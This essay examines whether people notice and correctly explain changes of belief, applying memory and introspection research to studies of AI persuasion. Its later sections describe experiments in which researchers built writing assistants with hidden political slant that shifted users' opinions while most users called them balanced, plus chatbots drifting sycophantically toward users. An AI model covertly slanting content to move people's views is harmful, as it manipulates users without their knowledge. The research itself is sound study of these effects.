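Michael Conway and Ross tested the second kind of error in 1984 with a course in study skills. Students rated their skills and then took the course, which did not improve them on any objective measure, as the researchers had expected. Afterwards the students recalled their first ratings as lower than they had been, which made it seem to them that they had improved. Students still on the waiting list showed no such bias. Schwarz notes that the students misremembered even though the researchers gave them incentives to recall their earlier answers accurately.

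People who rate their earlier skill lower after a course are sometimes making a fair correction, because they may not have known how to judge the skill until someone taught it to them. Researchers call this a response shift, and Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) list reasons why ratings made before a course and ratings recalled after it can each be biased. But Conway and Ross asked students to recall their earlier answers, and learning more about study skills doesn't change what those answers were.

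Patients show the same pattern. In a 1982 study that Schwarz describes, people with back pain recorded their pain before a treatment programme and recalled it afterwards. They remembered more pain than they had recorded, which made the treatment look more effective. Schwarz remarks that asking patients whether they feel better than before is the most efficient way to make medicine look more successful. Similarly, a company that asks users whether its chatbot has made them more open-minded would get answers that overstate the chatbot's effect.

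One could object that Ross's theory can explain any result after the fact. If people miss a change, they must have assumed stability, and if they imagine one, they must have assumed change. *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, a study of how Romanians remembered their political and economic past, notes that Ross accepted that people apply these assumptions only under certain conditions, but did not explore those conditions.

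The objection has less force where researchers have a separate way of knowing what people expect. Schwarz describes a 1989 study by Ross and two colleagues in which women kept daily diaries of their moods and physical symptoms and later recalled a particular day. Women who thought of menstruation as distressing remembered feeling worse on a menstrual day than their diaries showed. The same belief did not distort their memory of other days, so a general tendency to remember feeling worse than they did would not explain the error.

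*Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* reports an even cleaner test, because the researchers controlled what people expected. The 237 participants all wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem, and they used commercial tapes with hidden messages meant to improve one or the other. The researchers swapped the labels for some people, so that a memory tape was labeled as a self-esteem tape or the reverse. After a month, neither kind of tape had done what its maker claimed, but more than a third of the participants believed they had improved in whatever the label promised. Everyone's scores for both memory and self-esteem also rose somewhat. The researchers attributed this to a placebo effect, so expectation can produce some real change as well as imagined change.

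People may also exaggerate a change because it flatters them. *From chump to champ* (2001) proposes that people maintain a good opinion of themselves partly by criticizing their distant past selves. Participants were more critical of their distant past selves than of their present selves, even when ratings from the time showed no improvement. A person who has stopped believing a conspiracy theory might therefore remember having been more gullible than he was, regardless of how much he thinks people change.

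### Do people remember important beliefs better?

Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as their topic because they expected their students to have no strong commitment on it. Few had children, and few knew the research. Wolfe and Williams suggest that some students may have formed an opinion only when they first saw the question, which would have left them little to remember. Someone who has argued for ten years that the moon landing was faked has far more to remember.

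Research on memory for events gives some support to the idea that people remember a past belief better if they acted on it. According to Schwarz, people answer questions about rare and important events, such as how many times they have divorced, fairly accurately. Similar events blend together, so people remember a single spell of unemployment better than several. A belief that someone has acted on will be linked to rare and important events. A man who doubted the moon landing may well remember leaving a party after an argument about it, or the day he joined a group of fellow doubters. But people can fail to report even important events, as 42% of patients in one survey did when an interviewer asked them about an overnight hospital stay a year after it happened.

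Remembering events also doesn't tell people how firmly they believed something. Schwarz reports that people poorly remember how intense an experience was, because they can no longer examine it once it is over. His examples are feelings and pain, but confidence also varies in degree and probably fades in a similar way. The man who left the party can be sure that he doubted the moon landing, but he would find it much harder to recall whether his confidence that it was faked was 60 or 95. A study of persuasion depends on that difference.

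People might try to work out what they used to believe from how they behaved, but a new belief can alter memories of behaviour too. Association for Psychological Science's *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science* describes an experiment in which Ross and colleagues had some students read that daily tooth-brushing was essential and others that it wore away enamel. Students who had read about the hazards then reported brushing less often over the previous two weeks than the others did. The researchers had no record of how often anyone had really brushed, but two groups that differed only in what they had just read should have brushed about equally often. Some students may have been embarrassed to admit a habit they had just read was harmful, so misremembering may account for only part of the gap.

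People can misremember even their opinions on controversial subjects. School busing was one of the most bitterly disputed issues in American politics when Goethals and Reckman ran their experiment, yet the students who took part misremembered what they had said about it.

Research on attitude polarisation found the opposite error, in which people with opinions on a controversial issue often report that arguments strengthened their views when their ratings show no such change. In these studies, people read arguments on both sides of the issue, and researchers test whether their views become more extreme. Wolfe and Williams point out that evidence of polarisation comes mostly from studies that ask people how much they have changed. When researchers compare ratings from before and after the reading, they usually don't find it. Wolfe and Williams attribute the mistaken reports to poor memory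 for the earlier attitude. Alternatively, people with strong views may use a question about change to say how strong their views are, as Graham and Coppock suspected of the Alabama voters.

People may even remember important beliefs less accurately than trivial ones when the beliefs reflect on them. The theory in *From chump to champ* predicts that people will criticize their past selves most on the qualities they care about most, because those affect their self-regard most. People have little reason to misremember an old opinion about cats and dogs, but someone embarrassed at having once believed that vaccines contain microchips could protect himself by insisting he never really believed it or by portraying his former self as a fool he has outgrown.

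None of these experiments compared opinions that people had defended in public with ones they had kept to themselves. Friends who heard someone defend an opinion can correct that person's memory of it. But people who discuss an old belief often settle into one way of telling it, as converts do with their testimonies. On balance, people's memory of which side they were on deserves more trust when the belief mattered to them, but there is little reason to trust their memory of how sure they were, whether or not it mattered.

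### Sudden and gradual changes

In these experiments, people's opinions changed in one sitting, and the researchers asked about them soon afterwards. That is close to what happens when somebody discusses a conspiracy theory with an AI once, but less like talking to a chatbot every evening for six months.

A slow change in belief could be easier to notice than a sudden one, because a wife or a colleague has time to remark on it and it may affect what the person reads, buys or argues about. It could also be harder to notice, because each step is small and the person has no single moment to point to. Someone who has moved 40 points since spring will still find almost no difference each time he compares his opinion with last week's.

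Studies outside the laboratory suggest that people also misremember their earlier beliefs when those beliefs changed slowly. Gregory Markus compared Americans' political opinions with their recollections of those opinions years later, and Cathy McFarland and Ross did the same with people's impressions of the person they were dating. Wolfe and Williams cite both as examples of the same bias towards the present, although no experimenter had tried to change anyone's mind. The errors in recalled income and drinking that Schwarz describes also concern things that change in ordinary life.

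Many studies have found that people judge a past experience by its peak and its end and largely ignore how long it lasted. In one study, patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Schwarz compares two of them whose worst pain was similar. One patient's procedure lasted more than twice as long, so he was in pain for longer, but he remembered it as less painful because its final minutes were milder. This research is about feelings, so it may not apply to beliefs. But when users describe how months with a chatbot made them feel, they may be drawing mainly on the worst moments and how the experience ended.

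### Quiet influence and dramatic stories

People who use a chatbot to check facts or draft emails have no particular reason to think it is changing their opinions, so they assume almost no change. Ross's theory predicts that if their opinions do shift, they will report only the part they remember. People who think a chatbot awakened or ruined them assume a large change, and the theory predicts that they will exaggerate whenever they assume more change than took place.

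Surveys could then mislead researchers about who has been affected. If a researcher counted people as influenced when they reported a shift of at least 10 points, the survey would miss the woman in the example, whose rating fell by 20 points, but include the man, whose rating fell by 5. Collections of personal stories would miss her as well.

A dramatic story can be accurate even if the prediction is right. If a man's confidence that he has a cosmic mission rose from 5 to 90, and he assumes it rose by 85 points, he will report the change correctly even if his memory is poor. He will exaggerate only if he assumes a larger change than actually happened, and we can't tell how much larger from how dramatic his story is.

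A person's assumption about how much they have changed can also reverse. A man in a delusional spiral may say he has always sensed he was special, and so understate how much his beliefs have changed. If he later decides that the chatbot turned him into a different person, he may overstate the same change.

The prediction would be wrong if researchers who had recorded users' beliefs in advance found that people notice small shifts from everyday use, or that users who describe an awakening accurately recall their earlier ratings.

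## Can people tell what changed their mind?

Someone who remembers her old belief correctly can still be wrong about why she gave it up. Psychologists check such explanations by changing one detail of a situation for some people but not others. They measure whether the detail affects what people choose or believe, and ask them for their reasons.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case against trusting the reasons people give for their choices and feelings. They observed that people can't say how they recalled their mother's maiden name, yet answer fluently when asked why they like a friend or took a job. They argued that people usually infer these answers from their culture's shared theories about what causes such choices and feelings, and seldom find them by looking into their own minds. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the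 people there may only have considered why anyone enjoys a party, and then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

In one experiment presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers asked directly whether it had mattered, almost everyone said it hadn't.

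In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they hinted at (here, Tide), from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked whether the pairs might have had an effect, about a third agreed, but their agreement had little to do with the pairs' actual influence. For some answers nobody reported an effect, and for others far more students reported one than the pairs could have influenced. If an interviewer asks chatbot users whether the chatbot's flattery affected them, a yes may be just as uninformative.

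People also credited things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies lacked a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moved the readers were, but 86% of those who had read the description said it increased the impact.

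### Do outsiders guess just as well?

If people explain their choices with shared theories, outsiders who know the same theories should be able to explain those choices equally well. Nisbett and N. Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Outsiders, who had not seen the application, predicted how such details would affect their own ratings.

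In the table below, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Rating | Readers' explanations and actual effects | Readers' explanations and outsiders' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers knew very well what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but outsiders predicted those effects just as accurately. Nisbett and Wilson think this is because everyone learns what should count as a sign of intelligence, such as excellent grades. On the other three ratings, the readers' explanations were almost worthless, and outsiders made much the same mistakes.

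Nisbett and Wilson concluded that psychologists needed a stricter test of self-knowledge, under which a person's explanation shows insight only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has a general description of the situation. A person can therefore be completely right about why she changed her mind without showing insight, if an outsider would have guessed the same reason. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right when the real cause is easy to notice and seems likely, and when there are few other plausible causes.

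### What the critics replied

The article became one of the most cited in psychology from that decade, according to Big Think's *Richard Nisbett*. In a 1978 paper (abstract on PhilArchive), Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that it used the wrong statistical tests and made a claim that no evidence could refute. If a wrong explanation shows that a person lacks insight, and a right one shows only that they applied a good theory, it is hard to see what answer could count as evidence of insight.

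Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-application experiment and found clear evidence that readers did have access to what had influenced them. Each figure in the table compares group averages for just five details. These averages cannot show whether readers who were more influenced by the spilled coffee also reported more influence. Smith and Miller thought it more useful to study when people have insight than to argue about whether they have any.

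*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected. Nisbett and Wilson had admitted that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The 1981 paper also argues that agreement between participants and outsiders isn't evidence that people lack access to their own thinking. If a wife correctly guesses why her husband is angry, he may still know the reason without guessing.

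Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended the use of verbal reports in 1980, thought that their accuracy depends on how and when a researcher asks for them. People can report what they are thinking while they think it, but when asked later for their reasons, they often have to infer them. On this view, a user who comments aloud as she reads a chatbot's replies gives a more reliable account than one who explains her reasons afterwards.

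In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stockings experiment itself. Shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right and preferred the most recent one when they couldn't see a difference. Position would then have affected only the order in which they looked. A shopper who said she had picked the pair that seemed best to her would have described her decision correctly, even though she didn't know that position had influenced it.

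These replies undermine the claim that people have no insight into their own thinking, which Nisbett and Wilson's evidence was too weak to establish. They do much less to undermine the practical warning that people are very unreliable informants about why they acted or judged as they did. Nisbett repeated that warning almost 30 years later in an essay with the same title as their paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett, 2006). Even if some explanations come from real insight, a listener can't identify them by how fluent or sincere they sound.

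### Reasons for an answer one never gave

In their original experiment, published in 2005, researchers in Sweden asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then sometimes handed them the one they had rejected. Many people didn't notice the swap, a failure called choice blindness, and explained why they had preferred that face. The researchers knew these explanations were false because they had switched the faces. The explanations are examples of confabulation, in which a person sincerely explains a choice or belief but the explanation doesn't match what produced it.

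Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues applied the method to politics in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). In their first experiment, 140 people in Sweden used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 proposals, such as returning control of elementary schools from local to national government. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The tablet had secretly moved two of those answers across the midpoint of the scale, so that someone who had agreed with a proposal now seemed to have disagreed with it. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, but they corrected only about half of the altered ones.

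The researchers randomly chose half of the participants to explain their answers, while the rest only had to confirm them. Everyone rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. Opinions in both groups shifted towards the altered answers, and the change lasted. The shift was considerably larger among people who had argued for the altered answers. A second experiment with 232 people had the same results. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the altered answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

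Some participants probably went along with the altered answers out of politeness, or because they assumed they had misread the question the first time. But politeness to an experimenter is a poor explanation for a shift that lasted a week, and it doesn't explain why the shift was larger among people who had given reasons.

The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a belief they did not hold, and that explaining it can lead them to adopt it. If a man tells several friends that a chatbot's arguments persuaded him to give up a conspiracy theory, repeating that explanation may strengthen his new opinion, even if the arguments had little to do with how he formed it. The experiment doesn't show how often people confabulate in ordinary life, where nobody secretly changes their answers. To find that out for beliefs changed by AI, researchers have to compare the reasons people give with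 what changed their minds.

### An experiment that removed the facts

The closest thing to such a comparison is the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, in which 1,290 American conspiracy believers talked with OpenAI's GPT-4. In the standard conversation, the AI argued against the person's theory over three rounds. Costello and colleagues changed one feature of this conversation at a time for different groups.

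| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 |
| They told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| They told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| They warned participants that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| They barred the AI from using facts, evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

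Only the ban on facts and reasoning made a detectable difference. (Two other groups, in which the researchers measured belief differently, also had results close to the standard ones.) But each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the effect of the standard conversation. The tone or length of the replies could therefore have had a smaller, undetected effect.

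Under the ban, the AI still had to say that the theory was false, but it used stories, comparisons and appeals to feeling. It told one participant that theories about the Kennedy assassination were like a magic trick that loses its sparkle once you know how it works, and asked another to imagine the heartache of the families who lost someone on 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other groups. Only 2% of its opening messages cited a credible source, versus 80% in the standard conversation.

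The ban removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. It also made the AI evasive. In the no-facts group, 24% of participants' explanations complained that the AI was superficial or off topic, compared with 4% in the other groups. Some of the drop in persuasion may have come from irritation at an AI that wouldn't address their points. Still, the drop was large enough to be good evidence that factual argument, in a broad sense, caused most of the average change.

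### Did participants know what had persuaded them?

After the second rating, the researchers asked participants for a one- or two-sentence explanation. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then checked each explanation for 15 themes, such as facts and logic, politeness, expertise and bias. Outside the no-facts group, 584 people whose belief had fallen gave usable explanations. Costello and his colleagues report that these people overwhelmingly credited tailored facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise.

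Outside the no-facts group, roughly 54% to 63% of the people whose belief fell mentioned facts or logic in particular, based on other figures in the supplement. About 366 of all explanations outside that group (34.5%) mentioned facts or logic. At most 53 of these came from people whose belief had not fallen, because only 53 of those people praised anything about the AI. That leaves between 313 and 366 among the 584 people whose belief fell. The most common reason people gave was therefore also the feature that mattered most in the experiment.

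This match is less impressive given how the researchers collected the reasons. They asked "what about the AI's comments you found persuasive" only if a participant's rating had fallen, even by a single point. The question presupposes that the comments were persuasive. But a slider can move by a point or two for no reason, and some people whose ratings fell slightly denied that the AI had persuaded them. The question also directs attention to what the AI wrote. Someone who changed his mind because he typed out his theory and found it weaker than he remembered would have had to ignore the question to say so.

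The coding may also have favoured facts. The theme of facts and logic included appeals to common sense and any remark that the AI had dealt with the person's doubts, so a vague answer could easily qualify. The researchers told GPT-4o whether the AI had "succeeded" in changing each person's belief, which could have influenced how it coded unclear answers. But they instructed it to leave a theme out when unsure, and the coding errors they found were mostly in answers that didn't fit the general pattern, such as praise from people who hadn't changed their minds.

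A more important problem is that the main analysis of explanations left out the no-facts group. If people say "facts persuaded me" whenever they change their minds, those who received no facts should say it too. The supplement contains part of this comparison. Only 5.2% of explanations in the no-facts group credited facts or logic, compared with 34.5% in the other groups.

The two percentages include people whose belief did not fall, and the supplement doesn't separate them. Fewer people in the no-facts group changed their minds, so fewer had any persuasion to explain, but this probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The 5.2% is six people. If persuaded people in this group had credited facts as often as persuaded people elsewhere, only about 10 or 11 people in the group could have been persuaded. But belief fell in 11 of the 17 no-facts conversations excerpted in the supplement, and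 the group's average fall is too large to have come from those 11 people alone, so belief must have fallen in others too.

Participants' explanations therefore depended on the conversation they had just had. But the explanations could have matched what the AI wrote without matching what influenced the participants. Anyone who reads a conversation full of stories about magic tricks can see that it contains no facts, so they would not name facts as the reason it worked. Nisbett and Wilson's party guest similarly relies on a general theory of why people enjoy parties, but checks it against who was there. The no-facts results rule out the possibility that participants repeated a theory without checking it against the conversation, but they are what we would expect if participants did check.

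The theory is also obvious. Most people learn that evidence ought to settle whether astronauts landed on the moon, much as they learn that good grades are a sign of intelligence. It is flattering too, since few people want to say they gave up a belief because an AI was polite to them. Facts were prominent in these conversations and seem a likely cause of a change of mind, and there were few other plausible causes. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right under these conditions, even without any insight into their own thinking.

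### Trust in AI as a missing reason

Participants seldom mentioned trust, although trust in AI seems to affect how much people's beliefs change. Costello and his colleagues combined three experiments with control groups (the second one in *Just the Facts* and two published in 2024), in which 2,594 people had said beforehand how much they trusted AI. The conversation lowered belief by about 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, and by about 17.4 points among those one standard deviation above. In the experiment that collected explanations, people who trusted AI more also changed their beliefs more, but that experiment had no control group, so it is weaker evidence that trust affects persuasion.

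The researchers asked what was persuasive about the AI's comments, and trust is something a person brings to the conversation, so it would be unfair to call it a mistake that people didn't mention it. A woman who trusts AI may be right that a fact about the Apollo flag convinced her, and still not know that it would have convinced her less if she had been more suspicious, because she has only read it as a trusting person. Trust was not assigned at random, so it may also go along with something else that makes people easier to persuade.

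People did mention distrust when the AI failed to persuade them. One participant whose belief had not fallen wrote of having "zero trust in AI" and expected the technology to kill everyone. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would overlook influences that consist of something not happening, such as a stranger not being friendly. A lack of suspicion is one such influence, since it gives people no feeling to notice or report. Accounts of successful persuasion are therefore likely to understate the role of trust, even when the facts they mention did matter.

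### A match on average and one person's reasons

Even if facts caused most of the average change, a person who credits facts for their own change can be wrong. In the standard conversation, 52 of the 315 people who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it. In the no-facts group, 7 of 123 did. At that rate, about 18 of the 52 would have ended below the midpoint without facts.

Some people in the no-facts group changed their beliefs a great deal. One participant was 85% sure that the government was hiding the truth about UFOs. The AI compared such mysteries to the stories of hidden treasure that children hear, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%. If the AI had used facts, this person might have changed just as much and sincerely credited the facts.

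### How to tell insight from a good guess

Nisbett and Wilson's stricter test can be turned into a simple measure:

**insight = accuracy of people's own explanations − accuracy of outsiders' guesses about the same people**

Researchers could apply this test to AI persuasion by showing outsiders each conversation, with the ratings before and after it, and asking what persuaded the person. The outsiders need the full conversation because, if they had only a summary, participants could do better simply by remembering what the AI wrote. Researchers could also ask participants before the conversation what sort of thing would change their mind. If those predictions were as accurate as the explanations people gave afterwards, people would have learned nothing about the cause from the experience of changing their mind.

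The wording of the question to outsiders matters because people may have different theories about what persuades them and what persuades conspiracy believers. Costello and his colleagues note that researchers and the public have often assumed that evidence alone cannot shift conspiracy beliefs. Outsiders might therefore wrongly guess that patience or sympathy won a believer over, when the believer correctly credits the evidence. He would seem to have insight into his own mind, but he might only be applying the more flattering theory that people have about themselves. To check, researchers should also ask outsiders what would have persuaded them in the believer's place.

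The accuracy of an individual's explanation is harder to measure, because a person can't repeat a conversation without being influenced by the first one. But a person usually has several doubtful beliefs, so researchers could have the AI discuss eight of them with each participant, using facts for four chosen at random and stories for the others. Suppose one woman's confidence in her beliefs falls by an average of 15 points after facts and 3 after stories, while another's falls by 9 and 8. If both say facts persuade them, only the first woman's explanation fits her results well.

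A few ratings per person would give only a rough estimate, and the early conversations might affect the later ones, so the researchers would need many participants and a random order of topics. They could then test whether people who say facts changed their minds respond to facts more than other participants do. It would be evidence of insight if participants' explanations identified those people more accurately than outsiders' guesses did. If outsiders did equally well, an interviewer could learn as much about what changed someone's mind by reading the conversation as by asking the person.

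## Do people notice when an AI system shifts their opinion?

People have to notice a change of mind before they can explain it. That may be easy when an AI openly argues with them about a conspiracy theory, but people also use AI for tasks such as writing an email, where nobody seems to be arguing with them. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) studied this less obvious influence in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They built a writing program that suggested how to continue a sentence, much as Gmail does, and designed its suggestions to favour one side of a political issue.

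In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could insert them with the tab key. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but saw no suggestions. Everyone then gave their opinion of testing in a survey that included unrelated questions to hide its purpose.

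People who had written with the assistant were nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than people who had written alone. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list, so its arguments alone can't explain the shift. Roughly 30% of those who used the assistant never accepted a suggestion, yet their opinions shifted too. These people had probably been more opposed to testing than the rest, so their final opinions should have been less favourable. The shift therefore suggests that seeing the suggestions while writing was enough to influence some of them.

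In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. The opinions of people who wrote with it moved towards its side, while those of the control group did not shift. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others straight afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

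Dolan reports that most participants who saw the biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced. Most also disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or their arguments.

An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers had a similar result, and its figures show who noticed the shift. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others used an assistant that either praised or criticised social media. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. People who had used an assistant then said how far they agreed with two statements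 about the assistant.

| Statement | When the assistant shared the person's view | When it opposed the person's view |
|---|---|---|
| "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced" | 10% disagreed | 30% disagreed |
| "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument" | 34% agreed | About 20% agreed |

### Missing the slant and missing the influence

We can be fairly confident that most participants missed the slant, because the researchers had put it there. Independent raters checked a sample of the full sentences that the 2023 assistant suggested and judged that 86% supported the intended side and only 8% were balanced. Some participants may have seen unusually mild suggestions, but most of those who called the suggestions balanced must have been wrong.

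The answers about influence are much harder to judge, because nobody knows what each person would have thought without the assistant. The wording is also loose enough that a woman who already disliked social media, and took a good example from the assistant, could truthfully agree that it had "inspired" her "argument" even if her opinion had not changed. This may be why people who shared the assistant's view were more likely to report an influence. They also accepted more of its suggestions, so they may have meant only that it helped them write.

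Noticing the slant also doesn't protect people from it. Participants who knew the assistant was biased, because Williams-Ceci and her colleagues had warned them, changed their opinions as much as the others did. A user who says he noticed a chatbot's bias may be right and still have been influenced by it.

Some people may also have noticed a change but denied it because they were embarrassed to tell a researcher that an autocomplete tool had changed their view of the death penalty. Both studies treat a denial as a sign that the person was unaware, but questionnaire answers can't show whether someone was unaware or embarrassed.

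The 2023 study contains a clue that many people really were unaware. Jakesch and his colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had believed before writing, because they worried that people who stated an opinion first would feel committed to it. They had assigned people to groups at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same on average. But the recalled opinions differed between groups by 14% of a standard deviation, compared with roughly 20% for current opinions. Chance could account for part of the 14%, since each group had only about 500 people. If the difference is real, participants remembered their earlier opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been, as Wolfe and Williams's students did after reading about spanking, and so would have had little change to notice.

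This also affects the table, because the researchers used recalled opinions to decide whether the assistant had shared a person's view. They may have counted some people the assistant had persuaded as having agreed with it from the start.

### How many of the denials were wrong?

The average shift in a group's opinion does not show whose opinions moved. If half of the group move by one point and the other half do not move, the average shift is half a point. If everyone in the group then denies that the assistant influenced them, half of the denials are true.

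More patterns are possible when some people admit to being influenced. Suppose 100 people use a slanted assistant, their opinions shift by half a point on average, and 75 of them deny any influence. All of the patterns below fit those results.

| Who moved towards the assistant's side | Average shift | False denials |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 people, by half a point each | 0.5 | 75 of 75 |
| 50 people, by one point each, none of whom reported an influence | 0.5 | 50 of 75 |
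| 50 people, by one point each, including all 25 who reported an influence | 0.5 | 25 of 75 |
| Only the 25 people who reported an influence, by two points each | 0.5 | 0 of 75 |

In the bottom row, everybody is right about whether they were influenced. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that a quarter of the participants moved half the length of the scale after writing one short essay. But the two middle rows are both plausible, and one has twice as many false denials as the other. The experiments give good reason to think that many people are influenced without realising it, but they do not show that a particular person who denies being influenced is wrong.

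Researchers could narrow the range by calculating the average shift among only people who denied any influence. If they moved nearly as far as everyone else, their denials would be almost useless as evidence, but if they hardly moved, most of them would be right. The baselines in the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and her colleagues make this calculation possible. It would not settle individual cases, because people's answers to political questions also drift over several weeks without AI influence. The control group's average did not change, but some of its members may have moved up while others moved down.

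### Do people notice in a conversation?

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond One-Way Influence* that users cannot accurately perceive a chatbot's influence, even though they know it is addressing them. In their study, 266 Americans each considered one of 50 controversial questions, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two groups debated the question for at least ten minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began by taking the opposite side. In one of these groups, the AI also had personal details about each participant. The control group read a statement against their view and could search the web.

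Opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points on a five-point scale in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include people who became more certain of their original view and people who answered a little differently the second time. Neither chatbot's result differed significantly from the control group's, so the experiment found no clear extra influence from the chatbots for participants to overlook. The debates may still have had an effect, because the control group had also read an opposing argument.

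Jiang and her colleagues base their conclusion on participants' ratings of how similar the AI's position was to their own at the start and at the end, and how "sycophantic (overly agreeable)" it had been. The AI had usually drifted towards the participant, so these questions test whether people noticed a change in the AI rather than in themselves.

Participants noticed that the gap between their views and the AI's had narrowed, though they seem to have underestimated by how much. Allowing for the control group, the gap narrowed by about 1.8 points with the standard chatbot, or 44% of the largest possible gap of 4 points. Participants perceived a narrowing of about 2.3 points, or 29% of the largest possible 8 points. With the personalised chatbot, the actual narrowing was 48% and the perceived narrowing was 36%. If the two scales are comparable, which is uncertain, participants noticed between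 two thirds and three quarters of the narrowing.

An average can overstate how many people changed, but it can also hide large individual changes. Although opinions barely shifted overall, 7 of the 166 people who debated a chatbot moved so far that they and the chatbot swapped positions. If one of them says the conversation changed her mind, the lack of an average effect is not a good reason to disbelieve her.

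### Reporting a change while keeping one's convictions

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer study, in which 770 Italian adults talked to an AI once a week for four weeks. Each participant kept the same AI model and the same topic, which was climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. The conversations were open arguments. The researchers told the AI to point out flaws in participants' reasoning, and gave participants prompts for challenging the AI. After each conversation, participants rated, on a scale up to 100, how convinced they were of their "initial arguments" and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

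Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that participants' conviction was usually high and stayed high from week to week. Their reported changes of opinion varied much more, and many gave answers between 60 and 90. In one published example, a participant gave 100 for conviction and 50 for change.

Someone who is completely convinced of her initial arguments but says her opinion has changed a good deal may be exaggerating the change. Both answers could also be accurate. The question about change covers change in either direction, so someone who became more worried about climate change could report a large change while still believing everything she wrote at the start. "Initial arguments" is also ambiguous, because participants wrote a new opening message each week. A man who changed his mind in the first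 week could open the second conversation with his new view and remain fully convinced of it.

Carrillo and colleagues interpret the answers about change as a person's sense of having been influenced, not as a direct measure of changed belief. This is sensible, because the study has no measured change to compare them with. Participants gave both ratings only after each conversation. The earliest record of what they thought is their first message, which had to be at least 50 words long but included no rating. The study also had no group without AI. The analysis compares the overall patterns of the two answers but does not report whether the people who said they had changed most were also the ones whose conviction fell.

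The title's claim about "psychologically susceptible" people therefore goes further than the evidence. The people who reported the most change tended to be those who trusted AI most. They may have changed more, as people who trusted AI did in the experiments by Costello and his colleagues, or they may just have been more willing to credit the AI with changing their minds. Independent judges could help answer this by rating the opinion expressed in each person's first message and last comments, without knowing which came first.

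### When people can see their earlier answer

The best evidence that people can notice an AI's influence comes from *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, in which 304 Americans judged 24 statements each. Half were factual claims, such as where the Olympics took place in a given year, and half were opinions from an online debating forum. Participants marked their belief on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI's reply, and marked their belief again. They then rated, also from 0 to 100, how much the AI had influenced their decision. The researchers varied how confident the AI sounded.

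| Statement or reply | Average shift towards the AI's position | Average perceived influence |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 15.4 | 66.6 |
| Opinions | 10.9 | 54.5 |
| Replies with a hesitant tone | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Replies with a neutral tone | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Replies with a very confident tone | 13.2 | 61.9 |

Participants reported more influence in the conditions where their beliefs changed more. They also recognised that hesitant replies had influenced them least, so people sometimes notice the effect of an AI's tone. Their reports matched their actual belief changes less well for the other two tones, which they found about equally influential even though the neutral one shifted beliefs more.

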